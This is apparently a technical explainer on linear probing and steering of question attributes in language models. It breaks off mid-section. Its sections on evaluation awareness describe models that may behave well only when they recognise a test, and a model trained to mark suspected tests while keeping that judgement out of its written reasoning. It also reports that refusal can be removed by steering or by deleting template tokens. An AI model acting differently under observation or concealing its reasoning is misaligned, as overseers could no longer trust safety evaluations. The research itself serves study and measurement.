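# Linear directions for attributes of questions in language models, and tests of their causal effects

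## Residual streams, directions and attributes of questions

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of a given text is. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which turn the text into vectors (lists of numbers) and revise those vectors in a series of steps called layers. When the text is a question, the vectors come to carry information about the question, such as how hard it is, whether anyone could answer it, whether it names a person the model has no facts about, and whether a full answer would do harm. Researchers can often recover this information by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in one vector. They can also alter the vector while the model runs to see how this affects the answer.

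The weights in such a sum define a direction in the space of vectors. Work on these directions belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained networks. It has practical appeal partly because the information is present before the model produces a word. A developer could in principle use it to send a hard question to a larger model, or to flag one likely to get an invented answer.

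### The residual stream

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a starting vector for each, the embedding. From then on every token position has its own running vector, and every layer adds something to it. If h(l) is the vector at one position after layer l, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

where F is the function that the next layer computes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

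The formula is slightly simplified. F has two parts, an attention block and a small feed-forward network (the MLP). The MLP works on one position at a time, while attention moves information between positions. Each attention head takes a weighted sum over the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the current position. F therefore depends only on the hidden states at the current position and all earlier ones.

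Because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, the hidden state after layer 20 is the embedding plus the outputs of all twenty layers. Whatever layer 5 added is still one term of that sum when layer 21 takes its input. A layer takes input by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix, and a matrix whose weights line up with what layer 5 added will pick it up. Elhage and colleagues call this multiplication "reading" from the stream and the addition "writing" to it. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative, and they saw hints that some components do this. Their experiments used toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. *Talking Heads* later found the same arrangement in two trained language models, with earlier layers adding features in small subspaces of the stream and later layers picking them up there.

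The residual stream is additive, but later hidden states are not linear functions of earlier ones. If a researcher adds a vector v to the hidden state at layer 10, the hidden state at layer 20 will not simply be the old one plus v, because the layers in between receive a different input and pass it through non-linear functions. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* concludes that the architecture does not guarantee that adding vectors will change behaviour in a sensible way. When it does, we know this from experiments.

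Some models have more than one residual stream. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with several parallel streams and learned matrices that mix them at each layer. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to such designs.

### Directions and the linear representation hypothesis

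A direction, for present purposes, is a vector w of length one in the space of hidden states. The dot product of w with a hidden state h comes from multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. With w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3, 1, −2) it is 1.8 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.6, and geometrically it measures how far h extends along w. When a researcher uses it to read off an attribute, it is a projection score. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

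w·h(l+1) = w·h(l) + w·F(h(l))

and each layer raises or lowers the score by a definite amount. Researchers find w from labelled examples, for instance by subtracting the average hidden state of one group of questions from that of another.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features of their input as such directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace it to Mikolov and colleagues, who noticed in 2013 that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed offset represented gender. The name became common after Elhage and others published a 2022 paper on toy models. In 2024, Park and colleagues split the idea into three parts: word pairs that differ in one concept share a subspace, a linear probe (a linear classifier or regression trained on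 hidden states) can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. They proved that a suitable inner product unites the three, but only for the last layer, while experimenters usually get their clearest results in the middle layers.

Lee and colleagues criticize how people use the hypothesis. They argue that it is false if it means that all features are directions, and that no counterexample can refute it if it means that some are. They want researchers to state it for a specific feature, model, layer and dataset. An example from their survey shows why the wording of the feature matters. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello. Probes that classified stones as black or white reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes that classified them as the mover's or the opponent's reached 99%.

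The best-known exceptions are the days of the week and the months. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that models represent each set as points around a circle, and that two models use these circles to do arithmetic with days and months. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) re-examined the days of the week and found seven separate clusters that happen to lie in a ring, with nothing meaningful between them. Most attributes of questions are either yes-or-no or run from low to high, so a straight line might fit them.

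### Attributes of questions

An attribute of a question is a property of the prompt, which it has before anyone answers it.

| Attribute | Example prompt | What gives it the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | "In how many ways can eight queens stand on a chessboard with none attacking another?" | Few people can work it out unaided |
| Answerability | "What did Cleopatra dream on the night before she died?" | No record exists |
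| Ambiguity | "What is the capital of Georgia?" | Atlanta for the US state, Tbilisi for the country |
| Unknown entity | "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" | The player does not exist |
| Harmfulness | "How do I make a bomb?" | A full answer could help someone do harm |
| Test or real use | "Exam item 12 of 40: convert 68 °F to Celsius." | The framing marks a test; a traveller might ask the same thing |

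The Wilson Brown question comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which pairs it with the same question about LeBron James. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used sixteen pairs of prompts to contrast tests with real use. The prompts in each pair share a task and differ only in framing.

Some of these attributes depend on the model as well as the question. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the cases in between. Difficulty can also depend on who or what is answering. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, used one set of problems with ratings derived from human success rates and another with ratings derived from language models' success rates, and these need not measure the same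 thing.

Truth is an attribute of statements, such as "Hungerford is in France" (which is false), and not of questions, such as "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work by Marks and Tegmark on a "truth direction" that separates true statements from false ones across many topics. Experiments of that kind take the hidden state after a claim is complete. For example, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, take it at the end of a question followed by a candidate answer. For an attribute of the question, the hidden state has to come from before the answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, study an intermediate case, predicting from the question alone whether the model's answer will be right.

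An attribute is harder to separate from the model's decision about how to reply, because the two usually go together. Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could reflect either the harm or the coming refusal. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore studied harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the request, the activations for these exceptions were closer to those for other requests of the same harmfulness, but at the last token before the reply, they were closer to those for other requests that the model had likewise accepted or refused. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

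*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a late-layer direction in Qwen3-1.7B that separates questions the model declines from questions it gets wrong. The ten vocabulary tokens that score highest along this direction are all versions of "as", a common opening of the model's hedged replies, and the paper interprets the direction as a commitment to that opening. Under that interpretation, it would be a mistake to label it a direction for missing knowledge.

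### From the last word to the first answer token

When a chat model processes "When was the player Wilson Brown born?", attention heads in the early layers bring the first name into the hidden state at "Brown", so that this state represents the whole name. In the middle layers, the hidden state at the same position also signals whether the model has facts about the person. Ferrando and colleagues found this signal with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In Gemma 2 2B, the separation between known and unknown names peaked around layer 9. For a famous player, later heads would then copy facts such as the birth date from the name to the end of the prompt. The direction that signals an unknown name disrupts those heads' attention to the name.

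The tokens "born" and "?" follow. The question mark is the first position from which attention can reach the entire question, so it is a natural place to look for attributes that depend on the whole wording.

Chat models wrap each message in a template, and the template tokens between the end of the question and the start of the reply are called post-instruction tokens. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) lists Qwen's as a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens a new turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. These tokens are the same for every question, so if two prompts differ only in their questions, any difference in the hidden state at the final line break must have come from the questions, through attention.

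When Zhao and colleagues removed Llama 2's post-instruction tokens, the model could stop refusing a request it had refused before. This fits their finding that harmfulness shows up at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template. Difficulty differs from harmfulness here, since Lugoloobi and Russell often read it best at the very last token.

At that last token, the final layer's hidden state is normalised, and the unembedding matrix turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores are converted to probabilities, which are used to choose the first token of the answer. When asked about Wilson Brown, the chat version of Gemma 2 declined to give a date, but it made one up when Ferrando and colleagues added the direction for known entities to the hidden states.

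### Decodable, steerable and used

Three claims about a direction are easily confused. An attribute is decodable if the projection score, or another simple readout, predicts it on new questions. A direction is steerable if changing the hidden state along it changes the answer. The model uses the direction if the answer depends on where the hidden state lies along it in a run without intervention.

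AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of two measures of decodability. It is the probability that a random question with the attribute scores higher than a random question without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC requires no cut-off because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, replaces scores and labels with their ranks and measures how well the two orders agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. It suits attributes that come in degrees, such as difficulty.

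*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found a best AUROC of 0.86 across 35 open-weight models for distinguishing tests from real use, which still puts about one pair in seven in the wrong order. For difficulty, Lugoloobi and Russell reached a rank correlation of 0.88 with human ratings of competition mathematics problems, but only 0.58 with language models' ratings of school-level problems. How well difficulty can be decoded therefore depends a good deal on whether people or language models rated it.

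High probe scores of this kind don't establish whether a direction has a causal effect. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) states that "decodability is a property of a reader", meaning that the researcher supplies the probe and no layer of the model need compute anything like it. Steering tests whether changing activations along a direction changes the model's output, and the best direction for probing may not be the best for steering. Sadeghi and Becker found that the two differed for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models they tried.

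A successful steering experiment does not show that the model uses a direction either, because the added vector may push the hidden state to values that no real text produces. For example, when Gupta and colleagues moved a hidden state around the weekday ring in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the output changed fairly smoothly, even between the ring's seven clusters. Yet in tens of thousands of excerpts from web text, the hidden states fell only within those clusters. To show that the model uses a component, a researcher has to replace it with its values from other real prompts, or remove it, and find that the answer changes accordingly.

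*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a model failed to use information that could be decoded from its hidden state. The task had about fifty candidate answers, and the researchers kept only trials on which the model had chosen a wrong one. A linear probe on the last layer's hidden state still recovered the right answer 74% of the time, 37 times the rate of guessing. The probe recovered an answer rather than an attribute of a question, and the same information may well drive the output on trials that the model gets right, but it did not on the failed trials. Apart from the normalisation, the unembedding matrix is also a linear readout of that hidden state, so two linear readouts of the same vector gave different answers, and the model output the wrong one.

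## Building sets of questions that differ in one attribute

Researchers find most directions by comparing the hidden states of two groups of questions, called a contrast set. Ideally the groups differ in the attribute and in nothing else, because any other average difference between them enters the direction too. Suppose that being a test adds a vector u to a prompt's hidden state, and that multiple-choice format adds a vector v. If 90% of the test prompts but only 10% of the real requests are multiple-choice, subtracting one group's average hidden state from the other's gives

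u + (0.9 − 0.1)v = u + 0.8v

More prompts of the same kind make this estimate more precise, but it still converges to u + 0.8v. If v is much longer than u, the result is mostly a direction for multiple-choice format. Differences in prompt length, topic and source add similar terms. A trained classifier has the same problem, because training adjusts its weights to use anything that predicts the labels.

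A researcher has to define the attribute, decide where the labels come from, match the groups of questions on everything else, and hold out whole datasets and topics for testing.

### Attributes and labels

One name can cover several attributes. A "test prompt" may be a prompt from a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), a prompt whose wording announces a test, or a prompt that the model takes for a test. In practice, a prompt can have one of these attributes without the others. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that ordinary users sometimes test a model by trying to get round its safety training, and that a model may treat a benchmark item as an everyday request.

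The most direct way to get labels is to build the two groups of prompts so that each prompt's label is known in advance. A researcher can write the same task twice, once as if for a real user and once as if for an evaluator, or draw one group from a benchmark and the other from a log of real chats. Existing datasets take little effort to use and supply natural prompts, but the label then only identifies which dataset a prompt came from, and the two datasets will differ in many other ways.

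Human judgement suits attributes that come in degrees, such as difficulty. But people disagree, which complicates any comparison with a probe. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) used probes on sentence embeddings, vectors that summarise a sentence, to predict how many propositions a sentence contains. The probe's predictions were off by 1.53 on average, while annotators' counts differed from each other's by 2.03. The paper advises against concluding that the probe is more accurate than people, because it scored the probe against a cleaned reference and the annotators against each other.

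Labels can also come from the model's own behaviour, such as whether it answers correctly or refuses. These labels are specific to the model under study, but behaviour has many causes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes a benchmark that mixes easy questions about the period covered by a model's training data with questions about later events. The model gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the questions about later events wrong, so a probe for correctness may only detect that a question mentions 2025. The paper therefore adds obscure questions about the earlier period, which the model gets wrong, and fits the probe only on questions about that period, so that the date doesn't predict whether the model answers correctly.

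Two behavioural labels for the same attribute can disagree. Donnelly and colleagues cite a test of two versions of Anthropic's Claude by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 brought up the possibility of a test unprompted in 2.3% of cases, against 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The ranking of the two versions therefore depends on whether a researcher labels prompts by asking the model or by relying on its spontaneous remarks.

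### Matching the groups and holding data out

Two prompts match most closely when their text is identical except for one change. Some studies use templates in which only one slot varies. Researchers using existing datasets have to match the groups statistically. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) started with benchmark prompts (median length 248 characters) and chat requests (median 113). She sorted the benchmark prompts into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of chat requests for each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts per group. This equalises length but leaves differences in topic, format and vocabulary.

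Rewriting prompts can equalise format, but it can also introduce new differences. Devbunova used a language model to turn chat requests into multiple-choice questions and structured word problems, but some of the rewrites came with an answer already filled in. These answers hid much of the effect of format. A probe labelled 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests when the answers were present, and 94 to 95% after they were removed.

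A random split puts prompts from every dataset in both the training and test sets, so a probe that only detects which dataset a prompt came from will pass. Holding out whole datasets and topics removes that shortcut. A harder test also reverses the usual surface cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that predict what a request requires of a system. On ordinary queries, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three of the paper's labels right 94% of the time, compared with 83% for a classifier based on word counts. On 220 queries with misleading cues, the probes fell to 60% and the classifier to 39%, so the probes' lead grew from 11 to 21 percentage points.

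### Checks for surface differences

The simplest check is to measure how well length alone predicts the label. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, the number of tokens in a sentence correlated at 0.81 with the number of propositions, a higher correlation than two of the three probes achieved. After the paper controlled for length, the probes still had correlations of 0.40 to 0.49, so they contained information beyond length. The correlations for established rule-based measures fell to zero or below, because those measures had mostly been measuring length.

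A stronger baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses word counts but not word order. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested one on a set of harmful and harmless requests previously used to find refusal directions. It reached an AUROC of 0.993, and length alone reached 0.799. A probe that scores 0.99 on these requests may therefore detect only vocabulary. But requests for bombs usually contain the word "bomb", so a high baseline score does not prove that the probe has missed the attribute. To tell which the probe detects, a researcher needs prompts whose words do not predict the attribute.

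A baseline can use anything available without access to the hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* fits one to the year, domain, length and keywords of each question. It treats a probe as evidence about the model's internal information only to the extent that the probe beats this baseline by more than the noise between data splits. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trained a probe to predict in which of 135 families of physics problems a model is sensitive to shortcuts. The probe reached an AUROC of about 0.76, 0.11 higher than a baseline that used weighted word counts. But a baseline fitted to the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities, reached 0.727, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

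Shuffled labels test the procedure itself. The researcher assigns the labels at random, repeats every step and sees what score comes out. For a classifier tested on fresh data it should be about 0.5. Directions need more care, because researchers usually report the best of many layers, and some count an AUROC of 0.3 as equal to one of 0.7. For a direction computed from pairs of prompts, Noël flips the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging:

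d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ equal to +1 or −1

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two members of pair i, and n is the number of pairs. The flips remove any consistent relation between d and the attribute. The best score across thirty layers will still be some distance from 0.5 by chance, and a real direction has to beat that score. Comparing the direction with a random vector at one fixed layer is a much weaker check, and a direction for format would also pass it.

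The probe's mistakes can also show what it responds to. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear probes often classify accurately while relying heavily on features that merely accompany a concept. To show this, the paper built a deliberately wrong direction from 50 false positives, examples the probe had wrongly classified as having the concept, and compared it with the original direction.

### Probes for tests and real use

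If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, safety tests will make it look safer than it is. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for a direction that separates tests from real use in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They made six training datasets from five collections of questions. The dataset they eventually relied on has 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with the answers Yes and No. In each of the model's 80 layers, they subtracted the average activation at one answer from the average at the other. This gave one probe per layer for each dataset, or 480 in total. To score a new prompt, they projected the activation at every token onto the probe and averaged the results.

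The new prompts came from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark of what models know about their own circumstances, which includes 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment. With the best layer for each training dataset, AUROC ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. The yes-or-no questions gave 0.816 at layer 23, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation rather than spurious correlations. They then applied it to four collections of prompts that test models for deception, and it labelled 37% to 100% of each collection as tests. They took this as a sign that such tests already look artificial to models.

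The study itself gives reasons for doubt. Nguyen and colleagues chose the best layers, out of 80, on the same SAD prompts for which they report AUROC, which inflates the score. A probe trained on true-or-false statements about the world, such as one about whether cells are the complex units of life, reached 0.795, nearly as high as the yes-or-no probe, even though its training data included nothing about testing. Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that prompts labelled as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that real requests resembling benchmark maths problems tended to end up among the tests.

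Noël later showed that a bag-of-words classifier with 725 features could separate these SAD prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, against 0.515 with shuffled labels. The prompts labelled as testing are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, so "choices" indicates a test prompt and "write" or "me" indicates a user request. Unlike the yes-or-no probe, the classifier was trained on SAD's labels, so its score does not show that word counts work better than the probe. But almost any direction related to format would separate these two groups, and the baselines for length and special characters were too crude to reveal this problem.

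### Crossing format with context

Devbunova's study, published in March 2026, varied format and context independently across four groups of prompts. The groups labelled as real use came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Standard probes were trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests, as in earlier work. Paired probes were trained on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. Both were logistic regressions on the last token's hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of each group that the probes at layer 24 classified as tests.

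| Prompts | Format | Context | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from three benchmarks | Benchmark | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark | Free-form | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT requests | Free-form | Real use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark items | Benchmark | Real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's labels depended on format in all four groups. At every layer reported, it labelled more than 94% of the requests rewritten in a benchmark layout as tests. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone without that layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

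The paired probes followed the context, with errors of 5 to 7% on the rewritten requests. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn context once format stops predicting the label. However, a probe that recognised material from ShareGPT would produce the same results, because both real-use groups come from ShareGPT, neither test group does, and the held-out prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. The perfect score on MuTual supports this explanation, since the opening line of an everyday dialogue gives little sign of a test. On two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, the paired probe labelled none of the 920 prompts as tests, although all were written or collected for testing. A better trial would use a benchmark and a chat log that were both absent from training.

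Models asked directly whether a prompt is a test or real use also tend to rely on format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* tried this with Devbunova's prompts on a range of open models, and the best AUROC was 0.622. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.508 on these prompts. The paper also trained probes on SAD prompts and tested them on reworded versions of other SAD prompts. The probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98, even where the rewording cut the accuracy of Gemma's answers from 57.5% to 33.8%. The paper interprets this as evidence of a representation that does not depend on format. But the rewording preserved each prompt's meaning, and a question about the model's situation differs from a request for a lecture in topic as well as format, so a probe for topic could have done equally well.

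### Wording, model size and readout

Matched pairs keep the task text the same, but researchers still have to choose the wording that suggests a test or real use. Noël wrapped identical tasks in six wordings that suggest a test and six that suggest real use. Pairing each test wording with each real-use wording gave 36 directions for each of ten models. Directions from the same wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different wordings. Adding more tasks to a contrast set therefore does little to correct for an unlucky choice of wording. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine or ten wordings, and recommends reporting the score for each.

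The choice of wording can affect conclusions about model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied Nguyen and colleagues' method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and reported that the probes' scores rise with size according to a power law. It left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because they behaved anomalously, and they did not follow the trend. Another group later reported the opposite trend. Noël reproduced both results with four Qwen2.5 models by changing only the wording. The correlation between size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs of wordings.

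However, the upward trend across the 15 models held when Noël corrected for the advantage of picking the best layer, with the correlation falling only from 0.60 to 0.56. The trend was not tested with shuffled pairs, which would have required running all 15 models again. For the four Qwen2.5 models in the opposing study, directions from shuffled pairs gave scores 70 to 116% as far from 0.5 as the published ones.

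Size may also affect which cues a model uses. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six fairly small models whether prompts came from a test and had another model classify their reasons. Gemma 3 1B cited formatting or artificial-looking inputs 96% of the time, and Gemma 3 12B did so 66% of the time. They cited a known benchmark or the inferred purpose of the prompt 1.5% and 32.5% of the time, respectively. The models gave these reasons in reply to a direct question, and the reasons may not describe how they reached their verdicts. The study's probe results are less informative because AUROC in Gemma 3 4B was 0.44, 0.75, 0.44 and 0.72 over four consecutive layers, so chance may explain much of the best layer's score.

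The result also depends on which tokens are used to compute the score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used its sixteen matched pairs to compute directions in six models, and the best layer's AUROC exceeded 0.7 in each. In Nemotron 49B, however, the last token separated tests from real requests only in the earliest layers. Averaging over all tokens separated them in the middle layers, but with an AUROC of about 0.3, so tests tended to score on the side meant for real requests. A cut-off set with two other benchmarks then gave accuracy below chance, so the averaged score alone could not be used to identify the tests.

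All these AUROCs depend on labels for where a prompt came from. To find out whether the model had recognised a test, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be a test, and not to mention tests in its written reasoning. The sign nearly disappeared when the system prompt said that the interaction was not an evaluation. They then used directions from the original model to try to predict the sign from the trained model's activations just before it began to reason.

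Four directions computed from contrasting prompts, one from the same sixteen pairs, each had a median AUROC between 0.45 and 0.56 across four sets of prompts. On real chat requests, all four scored below 0.5. The sixteen-pair direction reached 0.931 on the reasoning benchmark BBH, but there the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Probes trained on passages in which the original model had remarked on being tested transferred somewhat better, and the best had a median AUROC of 0.661.

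The study covers a single trained model, whose use of the section sign mostly follows exam-like cues. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but in only 5% of answers to HarmBench. A direction for "an evaluator is present" could exist without predicting the sign. But adding the direction computed from sixteen pairs to the activations changed how often the sign appeared.

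Part of Nguyen and colleagues' original claim still holds. The activations of Llama-3.3-70B separate SAD's two kinds of prompts, and a direction computed from 203 yes-or-no questions separates them far better than prompt length or a random vector does. Whether that direction represents being tested is unresolved. Neither Devbunova nor Noël argues that models lack such a representation, but the paired probes that might have isolated one could still separate the prompts by their source. The claim that models already represent safety tests as artificial has the weakest support, since a probe for format could have identified the same prompts.

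## Computing a direction from hidden states

A researcher runs a model on every question in a contrast set and saves one hidden state per question. These hidden states form two clouds of points, one for each group of questions. Several methods compute a single direction from the two clouds, but they can give different results on the same data, mainly because they treat the spread within each cloud differently.

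### Difference in means

The simplest method, which Nguyen and colleagues used, subtracts one group's average from the other's:

d = μ₁ − μ₀, w = d / ‖d‖

Here μ₁ is the mean for questions with the attribute, μ₀ is the mean for questions without it, and ‖d‖ is the length of d. Many researchers score a new hidden state h relative to the midpoint m between the two means:

score(h) = w·(h − m), m = (μ₀ + μ₁) / 2

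In a simple example, hidden states have two entries, answerable questions have the mean (1, 0), and unanswerable ones have the mean (4, 4). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). The midpoint is (2.5, 2). A new question with hidden state (5, 2) differs from the midpoint by (2.5, 0) and scores 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.5. The answerable mean scores −2.5 and the unanswerable mean scores 2.5, so the new question falls on the unanswerable side but scores lower than the average unanswerable question. Centring shifts all scores by the same amount, so it sets the zero point without affecting AUROC.

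The method relies on the attribute shifting the average hidden state and on everything else averaging out. It fails when the groups with and without the attribute have equal means. For example, if questions with the attribute cluster around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the others around (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both means are (0, 0), so their difference is zero. Other linear methods fail here too. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) cites a proof by Belrose and colleagues that, with unlimited data, the best logistic regression does no better than a constant guess if and only if the group means are equal.

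### Logistic and ridge probes

A logistic probe estimates the probability that a question has the attribute:

p(h) = σ(w·h + b), σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training chooses w and b to minimise a loss, which *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) writes out for hidden states at the last token:

−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log p(hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(hᵢ))] + α‖w‖²

The label yᵢ is 1 for questions with the attribute and 0 for the rest. The sum penalises confident mistakes, and the last term keeps the weights small. The probe models the log-odds of the attribute as a linear function of the hidden state.

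The penalty α matters because hidden states often have more entries than the contrast set has questions, in which case many directions separate the training data perfectly. As α shrinks to zero, the probe approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the groups, which depends only on the few points nearest the boundary. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that the features with the largest weights in a logistic truth probe changed with the penalty, and instead used a direction that doesn't require one.

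For graded attributes such as difficulty, a ridge probe fits the ratings directly by minimising

Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

If H holds one hidden state per row, with the overall mean subtracted, the solution is

w = (HᵀH + αI)⁻¹Hᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. This assumes that equal steps in the rating correspond to equal steps along w. With yes-or-no labels, Hᵀy is a multiple of the difference in means, and a very large α makes the inverse matrix nearly proportional to I. A heavily penalised ridge probe is therefore almost the same direction as the difference in means, and lighter penalties tilt it away.

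### Why the best classifier may steer poorly

Suppose, in the example above, that the length of a question moves the hidden state along the second coordinate. Long and short questions are equally common in both groups, so length doesn't predict answerability. But differences in length spread each group out along the second coordinate, so let each group have variance 1 along the first coordinate and 4 along the second.

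The difference in means is still (3, 4). A classifier does better by giving less weight to the noisy second coordinate. Fisher's linear discriminant finds the best weights when both groups are normally distributed with the same spread:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹d

Σ is the within-group covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies within the groups and how the coordinates vary together. Here the formula divides 3 by 1 and 4 by 4, which gives (3, 1). This direction is about 35 degrees from (3, 4), and its AUROC is 0.995, compared with 0.981 for (3, 4).

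Steering instead aims to turn an answerable state into an unanswerable one, and the vector that does this for the average states is (3, 4). Adding 1.3 times the discriminant (3, 1) to (1, 0) gives (4.9, 1.3). The discriminant gives this state the same score as (4, 4), although the second coordinate has moved only about a third of the way. If later layers use that coordinate to determine whether the model abstains, adding the discriminant will have little effect. The two clouds don't show which coordinate those layers use. Multiplying the discriminant by Σ gives (3, 4) back, and Sadeghi and Becker show that this multiplication recovers the difference between the means in general.

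Marks and Tegmark described the problem in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) and tested for it using true and false statements. They computed one direction by logistic regression and another by difference in means, both from statements about cities. They then added each direction to LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states while the model classified translations of Spanish words as correct or incorrect. The logistic regression direction moved the model's output on false statements 13% of the way to its output on true ones, and the difference-in-means direction moved it 77% of the way, although the two directions classified the statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the figures were 55% and 58%.

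But the two vectors had different lengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each one so that adding it to the average false statement would raise that statement's score on the vector's own probe to that of the average true statement. Under this rule, the logistic vector is never longer than the difference in means, and it gets shorter as the angle between them grows. In the example above, the logistic vector has length 4.1 and the difference in means has length 5. Part of the gap in the smaller model could therefore come from the logistic vector being shorter.

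Sadeghi and Becker dealt with this by comparing directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. Their directions have the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

which runs from close to the discriminant, when λ is small, to the difference in means, when λ is large. For true answers and for positive reviews, classification peaked with λ near the average within-group variance. The AUROC there was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best much nearer the difference in means. On truthfulness, the best classifier had only 21 to 64% of its effect.

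Classifier directions sometimes steer about as well as the difference in means. The best classifier did so on sentiment, and in two of three models when the attribute was whether the model could answer a question and success was measured by abstentions. The two directions are also often similar. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) shows that they nearly coincide when the spread is similar in all directions. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), logistic directions had an average cosine similarity with the difference in means of 0.94 to 0.99 for three of four combinations of trait and model, and 0.80 for the fourth, where the groups overlapped more.

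For reading alone, using the covariance can help a lot. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared factual and hallucinated answers placed in the text, across three models and three datasets. The difference in means reached an average AUROC of 0.834, and a strongly penalised logistic probe reached 0.952. When they removed the component along the difference in means, the AUROC fell to 0.499. They take this as evidence that a single shift in the mean dominates the signal. But removing that component makes the group means equal, and by Belrose and colleagues' result a linear classifier must then fail. The remaining dimensions carry no linear signal on their own, though they can still improve a probe by cancelling noise, as in the example with question length.

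### Sparse autoencoder latents

A sparse autoencoder supplies a ready-made list of directions. In one common design it computes

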